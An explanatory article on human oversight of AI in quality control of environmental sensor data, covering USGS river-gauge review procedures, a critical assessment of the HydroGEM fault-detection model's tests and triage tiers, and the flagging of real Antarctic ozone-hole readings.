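# Human oversight of AI in the quality control of environmental sensor data

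## How a sensor reading becomes an official record

Quality control (QC) of environmental sensor data means checking readings after an instrument takes them, then keeping, flagging, correcting or removing each one. Agencies that monitor rivers, air and industrial emissions need it because their sensors stand outdoors, mostly unattended, where silt, ice, plants and failing electronics can distort readings. Forecasters use the results to issue flood warnings, utilities to manage drinking water, and regulators to enforce the law. For decades, trained staff did most of the checking by eye, with help from a few simple computer rules. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now screen far more readings than those staff could inspect, and some models also propose replacement values. Human oversight here means deciding which AI outputs a person must look at and who is responsible for the values the agency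 publishes.

River gauging is the clearest example of the older arrangement. The US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal science agency that runs the country's main network of river gauges, has documented nearly every step.

### Stage, discharge and the rating curve

A river gauge measures stage, the height of the water surface above a fixed reference level. Most users want discharge, the volume of water passing per second, and an ordinary gauge cannot measure that. As USGS explains in its guide to streamgaging, its hydrographers (the staff who measure rivers) go out to the site, measure depth and velocity at points across the channel, and multiply area by velocity. After enough visits, in drought and in flood, they can fit a rating curve: the relation at that one site that converts stage into discharge. A common form is

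Q = a(H − H₀)^b

where Q is discharge, H is stage, H₀ is the stage at which flow stops, and a and b are constants fitted to the measurements. Kennedy (1984), in *Discharge ratings at gaging stations*, also covers sites where stage alone is not enough and the rating needs another variable, such as the slope of the water surface.

In an invented example, a gauge has a = 40, H₀ = 1 foot and b = 1.5. When the sensor reads 5.00 feet, the height above zero flow is 4 feet. Since 4 to the power 1.5 is 8, the discharge is 40 × 8, or 320 cubic feet per second (about 9 cubic metres). A sensor offset causes a larger percentage error at low flow, so an offset that hardly matters in a flood can ruin a drought record. If the sensor read 0.3 feet too high at a true stage of 5.00 feet, the computed discharge would be 357 cubic feet per second, an error of 11 per cent. At a true stage of 2 feet, the same offset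 would turn 40 cubic feet per second into 59, an error of 48 per cent.

### Publication before review

USGS gauges typically store a stage reading every 15 minutes and send their data by satellite every one to four hours, or every 15 minutes when the water is high. Software then applies range checks. USGS's *Quality Assurance Measures for Serving Real-time Water Data* (1999) required a high and a low limit for every gauge with live data online, and the web software hid any value outside them. Staff were to set the high limit just above the highest level the equipment could record and the low limit just below the lowest possible value. Limits on sudden rises and falls stayed optional because the agency had no standard method for telling a valid jump from a false one.

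Filters this loose remove impossible values but miss errors that fall within the possible range. The 1999 memorandum therefore also told staff to look at the graphs at least once every working day, and suggested doing so more often during floods and droughts. The USGS still screens out improbable values automatically, according to its current *Provisional Data Statement*, which also warns that later review may change the data substantially.

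The 5.00-foot reading passes and goes online as provisional data, published before expert review. People act on such data immediately. In its account of the 2015 Texas floods, USGS says the National Weather Service uses gauge data to forecast floods at specific points on a river, and emergency managers use the same data to direct their response. Operators of nuclear power plants need real-time data on river flow for cooling. Members of the public can subscribe, through USGS's *WaterAlert Service agreement*, to text or email alerts triggered by incoming data.

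Provisional data are safety-critical because flood forecasters have to rely on them. USGS reasonably cautions users to think carefully before basing a safety decision on provisional values, but approval comes months after the flood, so a forecaster has no better number to wait for. The caution may also not reach many users, because nearly 98 per cent of requests for USGS water data go through web services that deliver values to other software, according to the agency's figures for 2026.

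### What simple rules catch

A flag marks a reading as suspect without changing its value, while a correction replaces the reading with a new value in the working or published record. A wrong correction can therefore hide the original reading, which a wrong flag leaves in place.

*Manual for Real-Time* (2018), a guide to streamflow checks from the US Integrated Ocean Observing System (IOOS), sets out nine tests for flagging readings, all simple enough to code in a few lines. They work best on faults with a distinctive shape. A spike is a sudden jump that reverses at once, often because of a transmission error. The spike test compares each reading with the average of the readings on either side. It catches a single bad value well, but spikes that last for several readings are much harder to catch because the neighboring readings are also wrong. A flatline, where the same value keeps repeating,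 often means that a sensor or data logger has failed. In the manual's example settings, the test flags the latest reading as suspect after three identical readings and as a failure after five, though a sensor on a dry river can correctly report zero for weeks.

Drift is a slow departure from the true value, so no single reading looks odd. IOOS says operators often cannot detect it without separate reference measurements, or correct it easily afterwards, because sensors do not always drift at a steady rate. Fouling, the build-up of silt, or growth such as algae, on the equipment, can produce the same slow error, followed by a sudden jump in the readings when someone cleans the sensor. Fouling can also stop the record altogether. USGS staff listed silted and frozen intake lines among the causes of missing stage data in Kansas from 1987 to 1999.

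A clock error attaches the wrong time to a correct value. The manual's gap test checks whether data arrived within the expected window, but it misses some clock drifts and jumps. Ice can hold water back and raise the river's surface while the flow beneath falls. The rating curve then converts a correct stage reading into an incorrect discharge, and both numbers can be within the normal range.

So the rules are good at catching spikes and flatlines but poor at catching most errors that produce plausible readings. They also flag real events. One of the manual's examples is a sharp dip at a gauge on the St. Johns River near Christmas, Florida, which a spike test would readily flag. A gauge about 15 miles upstream showed a similar dip a little later, so each dip confirmed the other. In real time, though, an operator could have used the earlier dip to confirm the later one, but not the reverse.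 The manual's flag scheme has one code for readings that are "suspect or of high interest", so a broken sensor and a record flood can get the same flag.

### The hydrographer's part

A hydrographer visits each USGS gauge about every six weeks to measure the discharge. Suppose that three weeks after the 2:15 reading the stage is again 5.00 feet, but the hydrographer measures 262 cubic feet per second where the curve gives 320. According to WMO's *A Case Study on the Quality Management System*, which describes the USGS programme, a hydrographer whose measurement is more than 5 per cent off the rating must find a physical reason at the site or measure again. In this example, a high flow has left sand on the riverbed and raised H₀ by half a foot, so the discharge at 5.00 feet is now 40 × 3.5^1.5, or 262 cubic feet per second. The curve is out of date, but the sensor has been measuring the stage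 correctly.

USGS's *Provisional Data Disclaimer* lists sediment movement, ice, log jams, plant growth and equipment failure among the usual reasons real-time values change after review. Most of these can make a discharge figure wrong even when the stage sensor is working correctly.

USGS's *Process of Analyzing, Approving and Auditing of Stage-Discharge Streamflow Records* gives the office two business days after such a visit to correct the online data. The office usually does this with a shift, a temporary adjustment to the rating. The shift's starting date can be hard to determine. If the sand arrived before 2:15 that afternoon, the reading's discharge should drop to 262, but if it arrived with a storm the week after, the discharge should stay at 320. The stage record may not show when the sand arrived, so the hydrographer has to reason from the shape of the rise and fall, the weather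 and knowledge of that channel. The procedure calls for the reasoning in writing, including the presumed cause of the shift and how it applies over time.

The analyst, often the same person who visits the site, also deletes erroneous values, marks periods affected by ice, compares the sensor with a reference gauge, estimates discharge for the gaps, and compares the result with the record from another site. Only then does the record move from "working" to "analyzed". Records in both states appear to the public as provisional.

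USGS's *Procedures for Processing, Approving, Publishing, and Auditing Time-Series Records for Water Data* (2017) requires a second hydrographer to examine the analysis and either approve it or send it back with a list of issues to resolve. Approved data have passed this expert review. USGS's *Clarification of Water Mission Area Policy on Continuous Records Processing* (2017) sets the deadlines: 150 days at ordinary sites, 240 days where staff need more evidence (because of an unstable riverbed or a hard winter, for example), and 1 June of the following year for rare special cases.

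The database then locks the record, but senior staff still audit all streamflow records, and no data may go unaudited for more than 15 months. A user's question about older data can also prompt an audit. USGS (2017) requires a revision when an error exceeds twice the accepted uncertainty of the data, along with a public note of the period, the date and the reason. If the accepted uncertainty at the invented gauge were 8 per cent, the threshold would be 16 per cent, so an uncorrected value of 320 in place of 262 (22 per cent too high) would have to be revised even after approval.

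### Measuring how well a check works

Comparing an automatic check with this kind of review requires a few standard measures. Suppose software screens 10,000 readings, 100 of which experts have found faulty.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,860 | 9,880 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged readings that are faulty, here 80 out of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of faulty readings that get flagged, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and here comes to 0.73. Accuracy would be a poor guide because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99 per cent of the readings correctly, compared with 99.4 per cent for the software.

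F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but users seldom do. A false flag on an ordinary day takes a minute of a hydrographer's time, while one that hides the crest of a flood may do much more harm, yet F1 counts them the same. All these measures also depend on experts' decisions about which readings were faulty, so a model that scores well has matched the experts, including any mistakes they made.

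### The scale of the work

In 2026 the USGS network has 12,330 gauges, and just over 9,100 monitor both flow and water level all year. At one reading every 15 minutes, these alone produce about 870,000 stage values a day, or more than 300 million a year. Looking at each value for one second would take about 240 hours for each day of data. Staff can keep up because they read graphs rather than single values, and because the rules remove the worst errors first.

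*UK-Flow15-QC*, an April 2026 preprint by Fileni, Fowler and colleagues, applies this combination of visual inspection and rules to the United Kingdom's 15-minute river flow records, which nobody had checked systematically. The records total more than 50,000 years of data across all stations. The researchers first plotted monthly statistics for each station and looked for anything unnatural. They found 329 issues at 316 stations, about 23 per cent of the total. Some records jumped after a gauge was changed or a reservoir was built. Others had flood peaks cut off at a fixed maximum, often because the rating was unreliable at high flows.

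Eight rules then checked every time step for negative flows, impossible flows, two kinds of spike, sudden drops, rapid fluctuations and two kinds of flatline. They flagged at least one reading at 1,070 stations, or 78 per cent. In the visual check, people looked for problems that would compromise a stretch of record, whereas a station could fail the rules on a single reading, so the gap between 23 and 78 per cent does not mean that the rules detected more than the people did.

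The team also used judgement to set the thresholds. A spike rule that fired whenever flow doubled and fell back flagged almost every station, including many with harmless small variations, so they settled on a fivefold jump, which flagged about a third. They chose it by watching how the number of flags fell as the threshold rose. They had no set of known faults to test against, so the counts don't measure precision or recall. For flatlines, they required a full week of identical values at low flow (672 readings, compared with five in the American example) and accepted that even a week could be natural.

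Fileni and colleagues also compared high flows with rainfall and with readings from other gauges in the same region. About 3.4 per cent of the high-flow events had support from neither. Those events clustered in the chalk country of eastern England, where groundwater can keep a river high long after the rain, so many of them may well be real. The team flagged the suspect values but left them in the published dataset for users to judge against their own needs.

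### Where AI can enter

A model can be used to flag, correct or approve readings, and the stakes rise with each step. A model that flags readings does the same job as the range check or the daily look at the graph, but is more likely to detect drift or ice. Its output can also determine how closely a person reviews the readings. For example, HydroGEM, a model for river data, sorts readings into three tiers of human review.

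Software can correct a sensor value by suggesting a change, which takes effect only if a person accepts it, or by writing the new value straight into the record. Reviewers of suggested corrections are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, especially when they have several hundred suggestions to clear in a morning. With either method, later staff need a provenance record, which lists the raw reading and each later test and edit, with who or what made it, when and why. A Californian tool for finding outliers keeps such a record. In Britain, reviewers corrected many flood peaks in the national peak-flow series, but the corrections did not always reach the underlying 15-minute records, and the differences became hard to trace because there was no version control.

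Provisional data become the official record when they are approved. After that, a mistake may go uncorrected until an audit or a user's complaint. The 2017 USGS procedure assigns approval to a second hydrographer. An agency that let a model approve records would remove the only person in the process whose job is to challenge the analyst's work.

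## HydroGEM: three levels of review for river data

In *HydroGEM* (2025, revised March 2026), Ul Haq, Lee and colleagues at the University of Vermont describe a neural network that screens hourly river records and sorts the hours by how closely a person should check them. The model can suggest a new value, but a hydrographer has to approve it before it enters the official record. The model changes human oversight more by marking hours as clean, because those hours get the least attention.

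### Learning from approved records

The model learned what a normal river looks like from data that USGS staff had already approved. Ul Haq and colleagues took 5,321 American gauges, picked the best continuous ten years at each between 2000 and 2024, and averaged the readings into hourly values. Averaging makes short spikes harder to see. For example, if one of four readings is 2 feet too high, the hourly value is only half a foot too high. The researchers then cut the records into overlapping windows of 576 hours (24 days), which gave 6.03 million windows from the 3,724 gauges used for training. They kept another 799 gauges out of training for the final test.

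For each hour, the network receives 12 numbers, including stage, discharge, the gauge's location, the area that drains to it, and how far the hour departs from the usual level for that month. The researchers left out rainfall and temperature so that the model could work at gauges with no weather data.

Discharge in the dataset varies by a factor of a million, so the software first puts all rivers on a common scale. It takes the logarithm of each value, subtracts the site's average and divides by the site's standard deviation. It then cuts back any value more than three standard deviations from the average to that limit. At a gauge outside the training set, the software uses the averages of all the training gauges instead, so a very large river's values may be close to the limit much of the time.

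In pretraining, the first stage of training, software hides part of a window and the network has to fill it in. The software may hide scattered hours or blocks of up to three days. In about a tenth of cases, it hides the whole discharge or stage record for one to seven days. To recover the discharge, the network has to infer something like a rating curve from the visible hours. This stage requires no labeled faults.

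The network has 14.2 million parameters and combines convolutional layers with a transformer, the design behind most large language models. The convolutional layers cover up to 61 hours at a time and detect short events, while the transformer relates hours that are further apart. In development trials, the convolutional layers alone scored an F1 below 0.40 on faults that lasted more than two weeks, and the transformer alone scored 0.45 on faults of one to six hours.

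Preparing the data this way may have made the model worse at handling extreme floods. The researchers dropped every window that contained a value more than four standard deviations from the site's average for that month. Rivers have long quiet periods and a few huge peaks, so this rule probably removed real floods along with errors. The limit of three standard deviations also flattens the top of any flood that exceeds it, which makes the flood's record look much like that of a sensor stuck at its maximum. Ul Haq and colleagues report that the model sometimes flags genuine flash floods.

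### Learning to recognise faults

Agency archives are a poor source of labelled faults because their flags reflect editorial decisions and don't cleanly separate sensor faults from unusual river conditions. For the second stage, Ul Haq and colleagues instead inserted 11 simple kinds of fault, including spikes, flatlines, steady drifts and clock shifts of up to three hours, into clean windows of data. The faults covered about 15 per cent of the hours on average. They then froze the large network and trained a small detection head, with about 11,000 parameters, to find the faults.

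The head uses the network's reconstruction, its estimate of what each reading should have been. It receives 11 measurements, such as the gap between the reading and the reconstruction, the recent rate of change, and the distance of each stage-discharge pair from a rating curve fitted to nearby hours. If the published discharge is 320 cubic feet per second and the reconstruction is 262, the gap is evidence of a fault.

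For every hour, the software then produces a fault probability, an uncertainty, and suggested values for stage and discharge. The uncertainty comes from Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units during training, here 20 per cent, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but HydroGEM leaves it on and makes 20 passes over the same data, which gives 20 slightly different fault probabilities. In standard Monte Carlo dropout, their average is the fault probability and their spread is the uncertainty.

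These outputs determine the triage tier, the level of human review an hour receives:

| Model output | Tier | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Probably sound, low uncertainty | Clean | Minimal |
| Probably faulty, low uncertainty | Faulty | A hydrographer approves or rejects the suggested correction |
| High uncertainty | Uncertain | An expert inspects these hours first |

A workable rule has to use both the probability and the spread. If all 20 passes give a probability of 0.5, the spread is zero, even though that probability leaves it highly uncertain whether the hour is faulty.

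### The test on American gauges

For the main test, the researchers inserted faults into clean records from the 799 gauges that the model had never seen. They used 18 kinds of fault, which were more complicated than those in training. For example, a drift might follow a curve instead of a straight line, and ice raised the stage while the discharge stayed the same or fell slightly. A geoscience professor and a research assistant who had been an intern at USGS reviewed examples of each kind and had high confidence in nine of the 18.

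HydroGEM scored an F1 of 0.792, with precision of 0.755 and recall of 0.832. About three in four of the hours it flagged were faulty, and it missed about one faulty hour in six. It scored highest on three types of fault that simple rules tend to miss: ice (0.76), drift (0.73) and backwater (0.77), where something downstream holds the water up. It scored lowest, at 0.51, on sudden changes in the rating. The sand at the invented gauge caused this kind of error, so a hydrographer's visit would still be the surest way to find it.

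Isolation Forest, a general-purpose outlier detector, scored 0.392, the best of the 11 simpler methods in the comparison. Most of the others were fairly precise but missed nearly all the anomalies. A limit on the rate of change, for example, had a precision of 0.767 and a recall of 0.016.

That comparison favours HydroGEM. The simpler methods set their thresholds from the same windows that contained the faults, and in some windows about half the hours were faulty. One method always flags the most unusual 5 per cent of hours, so in such a window it could catch at most a tenth of the faults. Agencies usually set limits for each gauge from its history instead. Ul Haq and colleagues did not include the agencies' own systems because they could not reproduce them without the internal settings. So HydroGEM clearly does better than generic rules on this test, but its advantage over a well-tuned agency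 system is unknown.

The suggested corrections removed 68.7 per cent of the error on average. At the invented gauge, an uncorrected discharge of 320 is 58 above the true value of 262. An average correction would reduce that error to about 18, giving a discharge of 280, still 7 per cent too high. That is a useful starting point for an analyst, but a poor final value at a site where hydrographers must explain any measurement more than 5 per cent off the rating.

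### The test on Canadian gauges

Real faults are harder to test on because someone has to know the right answer. Environment and Climate Change Canada, the federal agency that runs the country's river gauges, distributes both raw and corrected hourly values. Ul Haq and colleagues counted an hour as faulty if staff had changed its stage or discharge by more than 1 per cent. They ran the model on 100 stations without retraining it.

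Precision was 0.650, recall 0.567 and F1 0.582. The first two figures would normally give an F1 of 0.61, so the researchers probably averaged each measure over the stations. Matching hour by hour is a strict test, since a technician may date a correction from midnight when the fault began in the evening. When the researchers widened the flagged and corrected periods by 24 hours on each side, F1 rose to 0.70 overall and from 0.521 to 0.995 at one station. The model also flagged at least part of 90.1 per cent of the corrected periods.

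These scores are less impressive given how many hours staff corrected and HydroGEM flagged. Staff had corrected 42 per cent of hours in summer and 68 per cent in winter, and HydroGEM flagged 39 and 54 per cent. Over the four seasons, the averages are about 57 per cent for the staff and 47 per cent for the model. At those rates, a program that flagged every hour would score an F1 of about 0.72, well above 0.582. A model that flags nearly half of all hours will also flag at least one hour in most corrected periods, even with little skill.

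This is harder to judge because Ul Haq and colleagues say they chose windows in which staff had corrected 10 to 40 per cent of the hours, a range that does not fit the seasonal rates. But even at 40 per cent, flagging every hour would score 0.57, about the same as the model.

The HydroGEM paper also reports a precision of 0.991 when each hour is weighted by the size of the correction. This number means very little, because an hour that staff did not correct has a weight close to zero, so a false flag on it barely lowers the score.

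The American test is therefore the better evidence that HydroGEM can find faults, but it used artificial ones. The model did only somewhat better than chance on the real faults in the Canadian test, and its suggested values for ice-affected discharge also diverged from the Canadian corrections.

### Valid changes that look like faults

Rivers below dams are a particular problem because opening a gate causes abrupt but real changes in flow. In one test window with several gate operations, HydroGEM found every hour labelled as faulty, but nearly four in ten of the hours it flagged were sound (a precision of 0.622). Its suggested corrections increased the error in the record by 3.2 per cent. Ul Haq and colleagues explain that the model classified valid changes as sensor faults, and give this as a reason for expert review.

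The labels in this example are also doubtful. The test lists gate operation as a kind of fault, in a group that the two reviewers considered uncertain or disputed. It therefore appears to count as faults some changes that the paper elsewhere calls valid, so a model that correctly left them alone would score lower.

*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) describes a similar weakness in methods that learn how a working system behaves and flag anything improbable. These methods raise an alarm even when the system is working correctly but is in an unusual state. More training on stage and discharge may not fix this, because a gate release and a sensor fault can look the same in both. The dam operator's release schedule would immediately settle many cases. Ul Haq and colleagues suggest adding such schedules to the model, along with rainfall and readings from upstream gauges. In the meantime,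 an agency could send every flag from a gauge below a dam to someone who has the schedule.

### How much work the flags would create

Precision depends on how common faults are, so the figure of 0.755 will not hold for ordinary records. Estimating precision on those records requires the share of test hours that were faulty, which the paper does not give. Its appendix lists only ranges, with faults covering 3 to 9 per cent of the hours in some windows, 32 to 44 per cent in others and 44 to 60 per cent in the rest. If the three groups were equally large, the average would be about 32 per cent, so the calculation below assumes 30 per cent.

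In 10,000 test hours, 3,000 would then be faulty and the model would catch 2,496 of them. At a precision of 0.755, it would flag 3,306 hours in all. It would therefore wrongly flag 810 of the 7,000 clean hours, or about 12 per cent.

Ordinary records contain far fewer faults. Ul Haq and colleagues cite labelled USGS data in which drift affected 4.26 per cent of readings and spikes about 0.3 per cent. With 5 per cent faulty, 10,000 hours contain 500 faulty ones. The model would catch 416 and miss 84, and it would also flag about 1,100 of the 9,500 clean hours. Only 27 per cent of its flags would be right. The result depends heavily on the assumed share:

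| Assumed share of test hours that were faulty | Clean hours falsely flagged | False flags in 10,000 ordinary hours | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0% | 285 | 59% |
| 30% | 11.6% | 1,099 | 27% |
| 50% | 27.0% | 2,565 | 14% |

The paper gives one figure that might settle the matter, a "clean preservation" rate of 96.8 per cent, but never defines the term. If it means that the model left 96.8 per cent of clean hours unflagged, the workload would be close to that in the first row of the table. It could equally mean that the reconstruction stayed close to the clean readings, in which case we could not use it to estimate false flags.

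For the 9,100 or so year-round American gauges, the 30 per cent assumption implies about 33,000 flagged hours a day, of which 24,000 would be false. Checking all the flagged hours at a minute each would take 550 hours of staff time. But reviewers would look at a run of flagged hours together. If the average run lasted a day and took a minute to check, the work would take about 23 hours. The number of separate runs therefore matters more for staffing than the number of flagged hours, and the paper does not report how many runs there were.

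Fault rates also differ greatly between networks. *Comprehensive compilation and quality assessment of street-level urban air temperature measurements* reports how often automatic checks flagged temperature readings in European cities. A test for gross errors flagged 5.19 per cent of readings in Novi Sad, while seven tests together flagged 86 of 4.6 million readings in Berlin. Some operators had already cleaned their data, which may explain part of the difference. An agency would need to measure its own fault rate to predict how much work a model like HydroGEM would save.

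### What the fault probability means

The paper does not give the numerical boundaries that the three-tier rule needs. Its description of the design refers readers to the results, but the results contain none. HydroGEM's test scores are based on a single cut-off at a fault probability of 0.5, which sorts hours into flagged and unflagged, with no uncertain tier. Readers therefore cannot tell how many of the 84 missed hours would go to an expert as uncertain and how many would pass as clean.

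Setting the boundaries sensibly requires a calibrated model, one in which, for example, about 90 per cent of the hours given a fault probability of 0.9 are faulty. Ul Haq and colleagues report no test of calibration, and their training method gives some reason to doubt that the model is calibrated. They used focal loss, a scoring formula that makes training concentrate on difficult cases. In the formula's standard form, their setting gives clean hours three times the weight of faulty ones. A perfectly trained model would then output 0.5 for an hour with a 75 per cent chance of being faulty, because the three-to-one weighting cancels the three-to-one odds, and about 0.6 for an hour with a 90 per cent chance. A manager who read these outputs as ordinary probabilities would set the boundaries in the wrong places.

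Calibration also changes with the fault rate. Suppose engineers calibrate the model's output on data with 30 per cent faults, and the agency then uses the model where 5 per cent of hours are faulty. A fault probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, but the lower fault rate multiplies those odds by (5/95) ÷ (30/70), or 0.12. The odds become about 1.1 to 1, so the true probability is only 0.52, and nearly half the hours with that score would be sound. An hour scored at 0.1 would have only about a 1.3 per cent chance of being faulty. With the same boundaries, a smaller share of the clean tier would be faulty, but a much larger share of the faulty tier would be sound. The agency could correct for this by having its staff review a random sample of its own records.

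For CROCUS, a network of urban climate sensors in Chicago, Lee and colleagues also use a model that estimates how likely each reading is to be wrong. They combine this model, which is made of many decision trees, with cautious physical limits, and report that the combination catches subtle errors that fixed limits miss. The model uses positive-unlabelled learning, training on confirmed examples of one class and many unlabelled readings. HydroGEM instead treats approved records as clean, so it learns any faults that reviewers missed as normal river behaviour.

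Positive-unlabelled learning avoids that assumption but has its own calibration problem. If the confirmed faults are a random half of all faults, a model trained to separate them from everything else will give each reading half its true fault probability. To correct this, the developers have to estimate how many faults nobody has found.

Lee and colleagues also want users to weight readings by confidence, so that a doubtful temperature counts for less but stays in the data. This suits a study that averages thousands of readings, but it helps less when a flood forecaster with one gauge has to decide whether to believe the latest value.

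### Checking the hours nobody checks

Triage is most dangerous when the model gives a faulty hour a low fault probability and a low uncertainty. The hour is then placed in the clean tier, where a person is least likely to notice the mistake. Under the older USGS routine, someone looks at the graph for every gauge each working day.

Dropout uncertainty is only a partial safeguard against such misses. The 20 passes use variations of one network trained on one dataset, so they tend to miss the same errors. From the paper's description, they also appear to share a single reconstruction. If that reconstruction follows a slow drift, the gap between it and the readings stays small in all 20 passes, which will probably all mark the hour as clean. The spread measures how much the answer changes when parts of the network are switched off, so it can be small even when the answer for an unfamiliar river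 is wrong.

An agency can measure the confident misses by having staff fully review a random sample of hours from the clean tier. If they find no faults in n hours, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the fault rate of about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. If a share p of the hours is faulty, the chance of drawing n sound ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n. A sample of 300 hours with no faults therefore suggests that less than 1 per cent of the tier is faulty. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent requires a sample of 3,000 fault-free hours.

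In the example with 5 per cent faults, the model leaves 8,485 hours unflagged, of which 84 (about 1 per cent) are faulty. If all of these hours went to the clean tier, an audit of 300 hours would find about three faults on average and have a 5 per cent chance of finding none. Finding one fault would raise the upper limit on the fault rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent, and managers would have to decide whether that was acceptable rather than fail the model automatically.

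The rule assumes that the sampled hours are independent. Faults often last for days, so 300 consecutive hours at one gauge amount to little more than one observation. Staff should draw the hours from many gauges and dates. They should also see the surrounding record without the model's output, to avoid automation bias.

A random sample also contains few of the hours that matter most. If floods make up 1 per cent of the record, a sample of 300 hours includes about three flood hours. Even if all three are sound, that is consistent with a fault rate of up to 63 per cent during floods (for samples this small, the exact formula replaces 3/n). An agency that relies on the data for warnings would need a separate, much larger sample of high flows, and perhaps another for droughts.

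Even a careful reviewer will miss some faults, because a drifting sensor can produce an ordinary graph. Site visits provide better evidence of these faults. With one visit every six weeks, the 9,100 gauges receive about 79,000 visits a year. At each visit, the agency could compare the hydrographer's measurements with the tier the model assigned to that hour. The rule of three would not strictly apply, because visits don't happen at random times, but the comparisons would expose drifts and rating changes that nobody could see from the office.

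Any audit also needs a record of how each hour reached its tier. Ul Haq and colleagues state that every output comes with provenance information suitable for audit, but they do not specify a format. An auditor would need at least the model version, the boundaries in force at the time, the two scores and the reviewer's decision. The record would also have to include the random seed, which lets software repeat the same random choices. The spread of only 20 dropout passes can be off by about 16 per cent, so an hour near a boundary might change tier if someone ran the model again with a different seed.

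Ul Haq and colleagues report no trial in which hydrographers used HydroGEM's three tiers, so it is not yet known how much time the tiers would save or how often reviewers would approve a bad suggestion. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) found that such gaps are common in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies of ways to monitor and audit machine-learning systems in operation. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them under realistic working conditions.

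## The Antarctic ozone hole: real readings flagged as errors

Any check that relies on past records, whether a fixed limit or a trained model such as HydroGEM, can flag an unprecedented event as a fault. The best-known case dates from the early 1980s, when a NASA satellite measured extremely low ozone over Antarctica and the processing software marked the readings as suspect. British scientists using ground-based measurements published the discovery first.

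NASA's software flagged questionable ozone data but never discarded them, according to a letter from Richard McPeters, head of the NASA team that processed the data. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim printed the letter in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (IMS Bulletin, 1990), which examined the popular story that the software threw the readings away. Pukelsheim found colleagues who had heard the story but none who could support it. McPeters blamed the myth on a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview.

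### Why the limit was 180

NASA launched the Nimbus 7 satellite in October 1978. Its Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) measured the total ozone between the ground and space. Scientists express this total in Dobson units, 100 of which equal a 1-millimetre layer of pure ozone at standard temperature and pressure. TOMS made about 50 million measurements a year, and transmission errors and noise spoiled a small fraction of them. The software therefore flagged any total below 180 units. McPeters defended this as a reasonable check because nobody had reported a reliable measurement that low before 1983.

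The limit also had a technical basis. TOMS measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere, and the software calculated how much ozone would produce that light. The calculation is unstable unless it starts from a realistic guess of how ozone varies with height. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the software used 21 standard profiles, with totals from 200 to 650 units. It could not reliably process data far outside that range. A very low total was therefore doubtful both because nobody had seen one before and because the software had no suitable profile for calculating it.

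The team had little theoretical reason to add lower profiles. Scientists expected chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and air conditioners, to destroy ozone mainly about 40 kilometres up, where there is little ozone. They predicted that total ozone would fall by about 1 per cent per decade, but the October minimum over Antarctica fell by 40 per cent between 1979 and 1985.

A fixed limit could not detect that decline as it developed. A fall from 300 units to 181, for example, is a loss of nearly 40 per cent but would not have triggered the 180-unit check. Pawan Bhartia of the NASA team said in *Discovering the ozone hole* (Hansen, 2012) that there were hints in 1981 but the hole was not clear until about 1983. The team also had reason to distrust slow changes in its data, because contaminants had dirtied the optics within a year of launch and an international panel had judged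 the satellite's ozone instruments unsuitable for tracking changes as small as the models predicted.

### What the NASA team saw

Computers were slow, and the data processing ran nearly nine months behind. Bhartia and McPeters say the team processed the October 1983 readings in June 1984. McPeters's earlier letter gives July, and Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) gives August. In all three accounts, the team noticed a large increase in flagged readings. The team suspected that the satellite, which was well past its one-year design life, was malfunctioning, but soon ruled this out.

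The team next looked for a ground measurement to compare with the satellite data. They had long used the American station at the South Pole for such checks, and it had reported about 300 units where TOMS measured less than 180. The station's figure was wrong because its staff had taken the readings at the wrong wavelengths, but researchers did not publicly identify the error until 1986. Readings from Halley Bay, a British station on the Antarctic coast, would have supported the satellite data, but the British did not send them to the world archive that NASA used.

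In October 1984 the South Pole station sent its latest readings straight to the team, and these agreed with the satellite. Bhartia and two colleagues submitted an abstract in December for a conference in Prague the following August, where they showed the first satellite map of the hole. On the dates that Bhartia and McPeters give, the 22 months between the event and the conference break down as follows:

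| Period | Months | Main reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|
| October 1983 to June 1984 | 8 | Processing backlog |
| June to October 1984 | 4 | Wrong readings from the South Pole |
| October to December 1984 | 2 | Further checks and writing the abstract |
| December 1984 to August 1985 | 8 | Waiting for the conference |

McPeters's letter attributes NASA's failure to report first largely to the South Pole error. By this count, the error directly accounts for only about four months of the delay, although it may also have made the team slower to publish once it had better data. The backlog and the wait for the conference each took twice as long.

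### How the British team published first

At Halley Bay, observers measured ozone with a Dobson spectrophotometer, a ground instrument that compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one of which ozone absorbs much more strongly. Calculating one ozone value by hand took about ten minutes, so years of readings had piled up. Jonathan Shanklin, a young physicist at the British Antarctic Survey, wrote programs to clear the backlog. In an essay for the National Library of Scotland, *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole*, he describes preparing an open-day display to show that spray cans had not harmed the ozone layer. The recent values should have matched those from a decade earlier, but they were lower.

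Shanklin's superior, Joe Farman, was not convinced. Shanklin recalled in an interview with Norton (1999), *Jon Shanklin*, that Farman thought they could learn little from October values because the timing of the spring warming changed from year to year. An experienced scientist had thus also used past experience to explain away the low readings. Shanklin kept working through the backlog until the series was complete, and it showed a steady fall in the spring minimum.

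The team then had to rule out a fault in the instrument. In the southern summer of 1981–82, Shanklin had taken a new spectrophotometer to Halley and run it beside the old one for two weeks, and their readings agreed. Monthly tests with standard lamps showed no seasonal error. The observers changed every two years, but the low values continued. March values had not fallen, so a fault would have had to appear every spring and disappear by autumn.

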